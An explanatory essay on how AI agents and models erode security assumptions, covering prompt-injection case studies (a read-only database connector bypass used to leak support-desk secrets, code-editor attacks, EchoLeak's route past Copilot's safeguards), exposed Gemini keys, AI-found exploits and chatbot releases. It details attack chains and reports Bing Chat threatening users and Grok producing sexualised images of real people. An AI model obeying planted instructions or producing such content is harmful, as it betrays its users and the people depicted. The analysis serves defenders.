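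A model that can only write text can at worst give a bad answer, but an agent can act on instructions hidden in the text it reads. An attacker writes the instructions into an email, web page or support ticket, and the program around the model copies that text into the prompt. The model then requests a tool as the instructions direct. The program runs whatever tool the model requests, using the owner's credentials, and usually cannot detect whether the request began with the owner or with a stranger's text. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out, such as a comment that customers can read.

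Websites once had a similar problem. Developers pasted visitors' text into commands written in SQL, the language of most databases, so a visitor could type extra commands into a form. Developers fixed this flaw, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. The patch for Shellshock likewise aimed to stop Bash from executing text it should only have stored. Language models don't have this separation, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

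David C would rather have engineers treat the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges can persuade to act for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to design the system as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the agent holds. This is a worst case, since models often refuse suspicious instructions, but an attacker can usually try again. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and the attempts are independent, someone who submits ten tickets has about a 65% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

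### A database connector that was not read-only

The database connector that Park described is a small program from Anthropic that passes an agent's queries to a PostgreSQL database. Anthropic intended it to let agents read data but not change it. Before each query, the connector opened a read-only transaction, a group of commands in which PostgreSQL blocks any changes. But the connector accepted several commands in one query. The first could close the read-only transaction, and PostgreSQL would then run the rest without the restriction.

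*MCP vulnerability case study* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) disclosed this bypass in August 2025. A researcher had privately reported the flaw eight days after Anthropic released the connector on 19 November 2024. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch in April 2025. Anthropic corrected its source code in May and archived the project, but the ready-made packages that most people install still contained the flaw. In August, people were still downloading one of these packages about 21,000 times a week.

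TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* described an attack on another copy, which by then had been downloaded more than 100,000 times from the software-sharing site Docker Hub. Researchers at TrendAI, the security business where Park works, reported the copy to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and then removed the copy. The download count is a poor guide to how many companies were in danger, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly and the bypass matters most where the agent also reads text from strangers.

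To test the danger, TrendAI simulated a software company's support desk. An agent read customers' tickets from a database and answered in comments that the customers could see. The same database held a table of login tokens and other secrets, which the agent's account could read but customers could not. The researchers submitted a ticket written to look like an internal procedure. The agent followed it in two database calls, first reading the secrets and then using the bypass to write them into the comments, where the supposed customer could collect them.

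TrendAI concluded that nobody could have exploited this flaw before AI. That is hard to test, because the connector was meant for AI models from the start. The bypass may not have been necessary for the theft. The agent's job was to post replies, so if it had any approved way of doing that, it could have posted the secrets the same way. The bypass clearly added the power to alter or delete data in a database that its owner believed to be protected.

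Two further experiments by TrendAI needed no software flaw. In one, an agent with permission to update customer records read a malicious ticket and encrypted every customer's email address with the attacker's passphrase. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket, written with ChatGPT's help, and then repeated the attack on six models. In the other, an agent copied details from passport images into a database. Hidden text in one passport led it to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record, which the attacker could view. The researchers tried 200 such texts on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs, and most major vendors had at least one model that leaked something in response to at least one text. This shows that the problem was widespread, but not how often a given attack would succeed. The models they named in the encryption experiment date from 2025 or earlier,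 and newer ones may refuse more often.

The same kind of mistake has happened elsewhere. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services' *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a way to bypass the read-only check in the company's own PostgreSQL connector. An attacker without an account could plant a command in material that the connector would later process for a legitimate user. If the customer ran its own database server, the command might let the attacker run programs on that machine.

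### Code editors

The connector was new software with an old kind of flaw, but in code editors the features themselves were old. In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had spent six months examining editors with built-in AI agents and the AI assistants that developers add to ordinary editors. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received CVE identifiers, the reference numbers of a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Every product Marzouk tested was affected, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Marzouk named the flaws IDEsaster, after "integrated development environment" (IDE), the term for a code editor and its accompanying tools.

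One of the attacks uses a feature that helps developers avoid typing errors. Programs often keep their settings in JSON files, which can give the web address of a schema, a description of what the file should contain. When a developer opens the file, the editor fetches the schema and checks the file against it. In Marzouk's attack, hidden instructions lead the agent to read a confidential file and then write a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server and contains the confidential text. The editor requests that address as it always has, and the attacker reads the text in the server's records.

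Without an agent, this feature was of little use to an attacker. Someone could send a developer a JSON file that made the editor contact a server, but they had to write the address in advance, so it could not include a secret they didn't know. An agent can learn the secret first and then write an address that contains it, so the feature can now leak data even though nobody has changed it.

Other attacks in the collection go further and run the attacker's code. Code editors have a settings file where developers can choose which program checks their work for errors. If hidden instructions lead an agent to change this setting, the editor may run the attacker's program instead. The Hacker News pointed out that these attacks only work if the agent can write files without asking. But the affected products allowed this by default for files inside the project, so many developers were exposed without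 opting in.

Marzouk blamed the editors' threat models, telling The Hacker News that the makers of AI editors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years". The old assumption about settings files was that whoever wrote them was entitled to control the editor. That was already doubtful when developers downloaded strangers' projects, which could include settings files, but it was mostly true of changes made while the developer was working. It is no longer true when an agent reads a stranger's web page and then edits the settings.

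The companies disagreed about whether the features had become vulnerabilities. For the schema attack, three products received CVE identifiers and two did not, while Anthropic responded with a security warning to users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Like the Redis documentation, a warning makes users responsible for ensuring that the assumption about access holds.

Marzouk saw another example in automated systems that build and test software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that when projects there used AI to sort bug reports, a stranger's text could reach tools with access to the project's secrets. As a remedy, Marzouk proposes a principle called "Secure for AI". Software companies already describe products as secure by design and secure by default. Marzouk wants them also to consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over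 time, which means reviewing old features again when they add an agent. The principle is sound, but following it would take companies a lot of work, because a mature editor has thousands of features and add-ons, and reviewers have to consider them in combination.

### Office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and company documents. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft built it to follow strict permissions, and it can read the files the employee using it can read. Suppose a manager once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder the whole company could open. Employees could always have read it, but few would have known it existed or where to look. When somebody asks Copilot about pay, the spreadsheet may turn up in the answer.

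In the first section's terms, these employees always had access to the folder, but the spreadsheet was barely within reach. Copilot hasn't broken any rule in this example, and nobody has tricked it. The company had relied, probably without noticing, on the file being hard to find. A good search engine could have had the same effect, but with an assistant the employee doesn't have to guess a file name or even be looking for the file.

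An outsider could exploit the same reach. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security firm, found a way to steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees, a flaw they called EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past three safeguards.

The email contained instructions for Copilot but read like an ordinary business request to the employee who received it, so Microsoft's program for detecting prompt injection did not detect it. When the employee later asked Copilot about some internal matter, Copilot searched for relevant material, found the email and followed its instructions to put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links from answers, but it missed links written in an alternative notation that gives the address separately from the link's text. If the address belonged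 to an image, the employee's software would request it without a click.

The remaining safeguard allowed the software to load images only from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web pages to make previews. The researchers had Copilot write an address that sent the request to this service, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen details inside.

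The preview service seems to have been a tolerated quirk. It would fetch any address for anyone, but an outsider who used it directly would presumably have learned only what they had put into the address themselves. It became dangerous when Copilot, which could read confidential files, began to write addresses under the influence of strangers' emails. The attack also relied on two equally ordinary practices, which are that companies accept email from anyone and browsers load images automatically.

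Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Customers did not have to do anything, so the repair was much faster than for Redis servers or cars, where thousands of owners had to act. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause a concrete theft of data from an AI product in real use. They are describing a demonstration by researchers, since Microsoft reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. They also call the attack "zero-click", although it worked only if the employee later asked Copilot something that brought up the email.

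### Google's public keys

An AI service can make an old feature dangerous without any prompt injection. When a website uses a Google service such as Maps, it sends Google an API key, a string of characters that identifies which customer's project to bill. Google told developers to put these keys in the code of their web pages, where any visitor can read them. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that Google's security checklist for Firebase, a set of tools for building apps, stated that the keys "are not secret".

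Then Google let the same kind of key give access to Gemini, its family of AI models. Once somebody turned on Gemini for a project, any unrestricted key in the project could use it, including keys that had been on public web pages for years. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* explains that a stranger could copy such a key and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or run Gemini at the owner's expense. Google did not warn the owner. The person who turned on Gemini might be a colleague building a prototype who didn't know that an old map key was on the company's website.

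Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding exposed keys and recommends it in the same article. The company searched one large public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 keys that worked with Gemini. Some belonged to banks, security companies, and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. Willison (2026), commenting on the findings, notes that the company tested each key by requesting Gemini's list of available models. The count therefore includes every key that Gemini accepted, whether or not it gave access to private files or caused losses. It is also a minimum for the web as a whole, since no archive includes every page.

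Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle Security showed that Google's own keys had the problem, Google reclassified the report on 2 December from a customer issue to a bug. In January 2026 it classified the bug as a form of privilege escalation, in which someone gains powers they should not have. The first reply was defensible based on the code alone, which accepted valid keys as designed, but Google had overlooked what it had told customers about those keys.

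Some customers had lost money by the time Google closed the gap. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes Rod Danan, whose company used Google Maps and had never paid more than $50 a month. In March 2026 someone used the company's key to generate video and images, and the bill reached $10,138 within minutes. Danan had set a spending limit, but Google could raise customers' limits automatically. Google refused a refund at first, then reimbursed him after the article appeared. It told Johnson that the problem affected the whole industry and that most such cases began with customers accidentally publishing their keys. Most cases may begin that way, but Danan had published the key because Google's instructions said to.

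In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer described a bill of about $14,000 for a family tyre shop in Brazil. Another user suggested limiting how many requests the shop's website could make, but the customer explained that this would not have helped, because the thief had copied the key and contacted Gemini directly. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* reports a loss of about $128,000 at a Japanese company, based on research by the security firm CloudSEK. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) also mentions an $82,000 bill, but this may not be an example of the same problem, because it involved a stolen Gemini key that may never have been a harmless Maps key.

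Google fixed the problem in stages. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, Gemini began blocking long-unused unrestricted keys on 7 May 2026. Google stopped accepting any unrestricted keys on 19 June, about seven months after Leon's report and nine days after the theft from the tyre shop. It also planned to replace the old type of key entirely, starting in September 2026, with keys that work only for Gemini by default.

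This is the clearest of the four cases. Google had published its judgement that the keys were safe to expose, which was correct while a key opened only Maps, but a later change made it false. The same people could read the keys as before, but the keys now gave access to much more. Two details weaken the case a little. As PPC Land points out, Google also told developers in its Maps instructions to restrict a key before using it in production, and a key restricted to Maps could not open Gemini. Some of the 2,863 keys may also have been created after Gemini was already running in the project, in which case the judgement was false for those keys from the start.

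### Are these just ordinary permission errors?

A sceptic could reply that AI has little to do with any of this. Somebody gave a program more permission than it needed, or left a file open to the wrong people, and the agent merely brought the mistake to light. There is good support for this view, some of it from security companies. Datadog Security Labs present the connector's flaw as proof that classic vulnerabilities still matter. TrendAI trace the passport leak to the gap between the customer, who could see only one record, and the agent, which could read and write the whole database. The reply can be tested by asking what would have happened if a careful reviewer had corrected every excessive permission beforehand:

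| Case | What the reviewer could have corrected | What danger would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Database connector | An account that could read secrets and alter data | Leaks of whatever the agent needs for its work |
| Code editors | An agent's right to change settings without asking | Leaks through files that the agent must be able to write |
| Over-shared documents | A folder open to the whole company | Little or none |
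| EchoLeak | Possibly the preview service's place on the approved list | Any other way out for data |
| Google's keys | Keys that worked with every service | Little or none |

The reply fully explains the over-shared documents, and it explains Google's keys if failing to restrict them counts as the developer's error. It does not explain EchoLeak, in which the employee was allowed to read the files, Copilot was allowed to read them on the employee's behalf, and the outsider was allowed to send an email. A reviewer checking each person's permissions separately would have found no mistake, but the permissions together gave the outsider a way to read the files.

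The reply that "the agent only revealed it" is also incomplete, because the risk of a permission depends on who holds it. A company may sensibly let a support worker see every customer's record, because a worker who reads a ticket asking for all the records will not send them. The permission is safe partly because of the worker's judgement. When the company gives the same permission to an agent, it loses some of this protection, even though the list of permissions looks the same. An excessive permission that did no harm for years can then become an urgent problem that the company has to deal with.

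Most of the people who found these problems work for companies that sell protection against them (Truffle Security, TrendAI, Datadog and Aim Security). Their technical findings are still well supported, because Google, Docker and Microsoft confirmed them despite having strong reasons not to. Their broader claims deserve more caution. For instance, Park writes that role-based permissions control which tables an agent can open but not which rows. However, PostgreSQL has a feature that limits access row by row. Willison (2025) explains that in a similar scenario on the database service Supabase, the agent could read every customer's data because it used an account that bypassed this feature.

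### Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The simplest defence is to detect malicious text and block it. Honest users rarely notice such a filter, but EchoLeak shows how it fails. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Marking outside text as data and training models to give their owner's instructions priority both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither makes it impossible.

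Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable, because ordinary software enforces the limit however the model behaves. For database connectors, AWS (2026) calls a dedicated account with only the necessary privileges "the strongest control". An agent that only answers questions doesn't need an account that can alter data. But the account must still be able to read whatever the agent needs, and Datadog Security Labs found a further gap in Anthropic's connector. Several users could share one database connection, and an attacker could change the connection's settings so that other people's queries failed. Closing that gap required changing the connector itself.

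David C takes a stricter rule from a discussion between two software developers. When an agent reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent handling a customer's ticket could then look up that customer's orders and nobody else's. This would have stopped the theft of secrets in TrendAI's experiment and the leak of passport details. But the rule would be a serious handicap for an assistant whose purpose is to combine many sources. If Copilot had read an email from a stranger, it could no longer consult internal documents in the same answer, although an employee might need those documents to write a reply. According to The Record, one of the rule's proponents acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

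Another approach is to stop the agent from sending information to an attacker. Willison has argued that theft becomes possible when an agent combines private data, exposure to untrusted text and a means of sending information to an attacker, so removing any one of them prevents it. But a means of sending information is easy to overlook. Copilot's list of approved websites seemed to block every route out until researchers found one through the preview service. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft later gave customers options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations, though it may then miss relevant information. Blocking routes out also doesn't stop an attacker who wants to damage data, as in the experiment with encrypted email addresses.

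Asking a person to approve each risky action would have interrupted the attacks that changed an editor's settings. But it also removes part of the reason for using an agent, and a developer who has to approve hundreds of harmless changes a day will probably stop reading them. It may be better to let the agent edit ordinary code freely and ask for approval only before changing files that control which programs the editor runs.

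Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get past other defences. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so David C suggests watching for failed tool requests as an early sign of an attack. TrendAI made seven attempts at the encryption attack, which supports this, but an attacker with access to the same model could practise elsewhere first. Once an attack works, the records may show only an authorised agent using authorised tools.

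Google's problem was easier to solve because a program that checks a key can enforce an exact rule. Gemini can reject every key whose owner did not intend it for Gemini. Honest customers have to replace keys and update their software, but they lose no capability. There is no equivalent fix for agents that read strangers' text. David C advises that if a company cannot accept the risk that remains after limiting an agent's powers, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

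## Does cheap AI hacking skill widen access where nothing was opened?

In most of the cases so far, somebody changed the system, for instance by connecting it to a network or attaching an agent to it. When attackers use AI, a flaw may become dangerous without any such change. Suppose a small company runs an old program with a known flaw that an expert would need three weeks to work out how to exploit. At $1,000 per working day, the labour would cost $15,000, but a thief could expect to make only about $5,000 from the company. The company leaves the flaw in place because nobody with the skill has a reason to exploit it. If an AI model can do the same work for $1,000, the attack becomes profitable.

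Strictly speaking, access to the program has not widened, because strangers could always send it input, but many more of them can now reach the flaw. The company's safety judgement depended on an assumption about attackers' skill that is no longer true. The flaw's CVSS score would not change, because it is calculated as if the attacker has already found the flaw.

Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that AI could "turn rare expertise into commodity capabilities" by reducing the skill, cost and time an attack requires. They thought two common assumptions had already failed: that owners have time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known, and that keeping the details secret stops attackers from exploiting it.

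### Old flaws that Anthropic's model found

The most detailed evidence about finding flaws comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company at first gave to only about 50 organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

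One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver confirms which stretches of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each confirmed stretch was plausible but did not check the start, which was usually harmless. A second mistake was in code that seemed impossible to trigger, because the same number would have had to be both below one limit and above a higher one. But with the start unchecked, an attacker could send a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and both comparisons came out true, which crashed the machine.

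A reviewer who noticed only one of these mistakes could reasonably have left it alone. Discovering the combination took a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, that let a stranger take complete control of some file servers over the internet. It then wrote a working exploit without human help, all within several hours. An outside company had shown that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's usual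 protections, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

The model could also exploit flaws that were already public. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It tried to write programs that would use them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The researchers describe two of the exploits in detail. One cost less than $1,000 and the other less than $2,000, and each took the model a day or less. Both needed a permission that most well-protected machines don't grant.

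The model clearly lowers the skill its user needs, but Anthropic's anecdotes do not show how far it does so for an ordinary criminal. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. But these engineers worked at the company that built the model, with specialists nearby. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was more cautious, describing the danger as coming from AI tools used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", The Record reported.

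Outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's findings when the company published them, because over 99% of the flaws still had no patch. Professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. The model also found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

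Like Shellshock, the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws seem to have been unknown, so nobody had decided to leave them in place because they were hard to exploit. They are good evidence that a program's long survival is a poor guide to its safety, but weaker evidence that AI has invalidated an actual assessment. Known flaws that an owner has chosen not to repair fit the argument better. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had these in mind when he warned of "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", as reported in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). His examples included companies that keep running systems that their manufacturers no longer support.

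### What attackers have done with AI

A low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. These firewalls had management pages that anyone online could open, protected only by weak passwords. The attacker, who may have been one person or a small group, tried common passwords and then copied each firewall's settings, which contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it. In several organisations, the attacker also stole the full database of staff logins.

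Amazon's researchers could see how the attacker worked because the attacker had left plans and code on a server open to the public. At least two AI services had written attack plans and many custom tools. The attacker also noted repeated failures. When a victim had installed its updates or closed unneeded connections, the attacker usually could not adapt and moved on to another target.

Amazon concluded that this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the custom tools, but less so for the break-ins. Criminals had taken over large numbers of open Redis servers years earlier without any language model, and guessing weak passwords is just as easy to automate. The attacker reached the firewalls through a management page that the owners had left open to the internet, rather than through a software flaw, so any assumption that only the owners'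 staff could get in was false from the start. After that, AI mainly saved the attacker labour.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used software designed to test an organisation's own defences, and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that these agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

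But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents' activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This matches an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates. It also helps reconcile the announcement with what officials had said three weeks earlier, that software companies were finding many more flaws but attacks had not yet risen to match. Both can be true if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses and not on the newly discovered flaws.

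Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with 303 in the whole of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. The total since the start of April was 2,094, so the average from April to August was about 192 a month. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the Japanese news site Nippon.com, described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

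We cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase AI caused. They count reports from companies, and one successful attack can lead to many reports if the victim stores data for other businesses. Nippon.com's later article, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that this may explain part of the increase. Companies may also report a break-in long after it happened. AI probably contributed, given what the NCSC was seeing in the same months, but a fivefold rise in reports does not mean that AI made attacks five times as common.

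Better models may also be capable of more than the attacks seen so far have shown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Still, Amazon's attacker had given up on well-protected networks only ten months earlier. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

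### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and a repair then protects everybody who installs it. Linux developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026. The British government tested AI on its own networks, extending a planned four-week trial after the early work, and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. Martin reports that the NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can change them. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could gain more at first.

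In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, explained why defenders may be slower to benefit. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether its exploit worked, and it can try again if it didn't. A defender's agent has no such clear signal, and it works on systems that people are using, where a bad patch could cut off every employee who works from home. A person therefore has to approve the agent's actions, which makes it much slower.

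The delay before owners install a patch matters even more. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Suppose this used to take them 14 days. A company that installed patches after 30 days was exposed for 16 days, while one that took 10 days was not exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the slower company is exposed for 29 days and the faster one for 9. The faster company followed a sensible schedule, but that schedule was safe only while attackers needed at least 10 days.

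Installing every patch immediately would close most of this gap, but a faulty patch can stop important software from working, so large organisations test patches first. In the Schneier on Security post *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier hopes that AI will speed up this testing by trying patches on a copy of the organisation's systems. He is less confident that AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires a broader understanding of the program. A reader replied that safety-regulated industries cannot install a fix as soon as they have one, and that changing their rules will take years.

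Some equipment will never receive a patch. Schneier's examples are internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and industrial machines, many of which have no security team. Using AI for defense can even make their owners less safe. If a camera contains the same open-source code as a popular server, the server's developers may use AI to find a flaw in that code, then repair it and publish the patch. The servers are then safer, but attackers have learned from the patch how to break into the camera. AI could therefore make well-maintained systems safer overall while making neglected ones much more dangerous.

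### When is "too hard to exploit" still a good reason?

That depends on why the flaw is hard to exploit. If the only obstacle is the need for rare knowledge or weeks of tedious work, that is no longer a good reason to leave the flaw in anything strangers can reach over the internet, especially when a patch is public, since the patch removes much of the attacker's remaining work. Carlini and colleagues similarly distinguish protections that only slow an attacker down, which AI may weaken considerably, from "hard barriers", which still block an attack.

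It can be difficult to tell which kind a protection is. One of their examples of a hard barrier is placing important data at random locations in a computer's memory to hide it from attackers. Yet they also describe Mythos Preview using a second flaw to discover the location. In the FreeBSD case, an attacker needed details of the server that would have taken up to 4.3 billion guesses, but some servers gave away most of this information to anyone who sent a different request. Both protections depended on a secret that was easier to obtain than it first appeared.

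A flaw can still be reasonable to tolerate if exploiting it requires something a model cannot supply, such as physical access to a locked room or a long, random key that the system does not reveal. An owner may also accept a flaw in a system that holds nothing valuable and has no connection to anything important, because an attack would do little harm however easy it became.

Owners of equipment they cannot patch or afford to replace need a different justification. A factory might keep an old controller with a known flaw if it disconnects the controller from the office network and lets only one well-maintained computer send it commands. An attacker would then have to break into that computer first or get inside the factory. If the factory leaves the controller on the office network because exploiting the flaw would take an expert several weeks, it relies on an estimate that one new AI model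 could make obsolete.

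## What changes when an AI model moves from a few testers to the public?

In the cases so far, the flaw was in software, including the software around an AI agent. A language model can also have a flaw in its own behaviour, such as a tendency to insult people who argue with it for an hour. Its developer may notice this in a trial and tolerate it, or may never see it because no tester argues for that long. When the model goes public, it may get new kinds of users, a new interface and far more use. Four releases between 2016 and 2026 show how much each of these changes can matter.

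### Two early cases: Tay and Bing Chat

In March 2016, Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter, then withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft had already succeeded with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which it released in China in 2014, according to Santa Clara University. Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, said this success had made the company curious about how such a chatbot would do in "a radically different cultural environment".

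Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users but did not explain how it worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that people told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. If so, the attack relied on Tay learning from anyone who talked to it, which is harmless only while most people teach it harmless things.

XiaoIce had millions of users on a public social network, so neither heavy use nor a public setting can explain the difference between the two chatbots. The users' behaviour and the rules they lived under explain it better. Fortune pointed out that XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped people who tried to corrupt it. XiaoIce's good record therefore depended partly on state censorship, a safeguard that Microsoft could not take to Twitter.

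Microsoft could not have discovered this problem from two years of success in China. It had also prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse, according to Lee, who admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". But the company could have predicted without a test that some Twitter users would organise to embarrass a corporate chatbot.

Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. In the best-known example, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day.

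Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but a user had already discovered them in a limited public test. In November 2022, the user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot called Sydney, which had insulted them and told them that nobody would believe their complaint. After its launch, Bing Chat also revealed to users that its internal name was Sydney. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the post in February 2023 and asked what Microsoft had known.

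The post proves that the company had received a complaint, but not that the people who approved the launch had read it. Microsoft said it had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020 with earlier models, so its engineers may have thought that any hostility came from a version they were about to replace. That would explain why they did not delay the launch, but it would also have been a good reason to test the new version in long, argumentative conversations first.

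The interface probably made little difference, since it was a chat window both before and after the launch. The new users mattered more, because many were journalists and engineers who deliberately pushed the chatbot to its limits. Heavier use made hostile replies more frequent and much better known, but it did not create the fault, which at least one tester had seen months earlier. Like the network block that protected Fiat Chrysler's cars, the limit on questions put the fault out of most users' reach without removing it.

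### Grok's edit button

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, including photographs other people had posted of themselves, without the consent of the people pictured. Users soon had Grok produce large numbers of pictures of real women, and some children, in bikinis or transparent clothes.

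Grok could do this before the button existed. In May 2025, the technology site 404 Media reported that men were replying to women's photographs on X by asking Grok to undress the women, and that Grok often responded with a picture of the woman in underwear or a bikini. Those users had to know that Grok would do this and type the request publicly under the woman's post, whereas the button put the same ability beside every photograph.

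The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X in the nine days from 31 December, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, studied a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over eleven days. It estimated that three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's estimate covers men and children as well as women, which explains part of the difference. It also includes images that Grok generated from scratch, not only altered photographs of real people.

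The effects of the button and the volume of use can be roughly separated by date. In the nine days before 31 December, Grok posted only about 300,000 images, although the button was available for most of that time. The number rose about fourteenfold after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The button made the abuse easy, but it seems to have become popular because of the publicity. Each result also appeared in public, so other users could see what to ask for. New users were the least important of the three changes, since X already had hundreds of millions of users and had offered Grok to everyone for free for about a year.

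Heavy use also made a rare outcome common. If the campaign group's estimate is right, about one image in 200 appeared to show a sexualised child. A tester who made 50 ordinary edits would probably have seen none.

xAI did not need a larger test to foresee the main problem, however. The reports from May had described the behaviour, the victims and the wording of the requests. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a company ignoring a warning, because xAI made a known abuse easier when it could have blocked it first.

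X restricted the feature in two steps. On 9 January 2026, it stopped Grok from making images in public replies for non-paying users, who could still edit pictures with the button and in Grok's separate app. On 14 January, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. These steps reduced the number of public images, but Grok could still make them. When nine Reuters reporters then asked it to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 requests.

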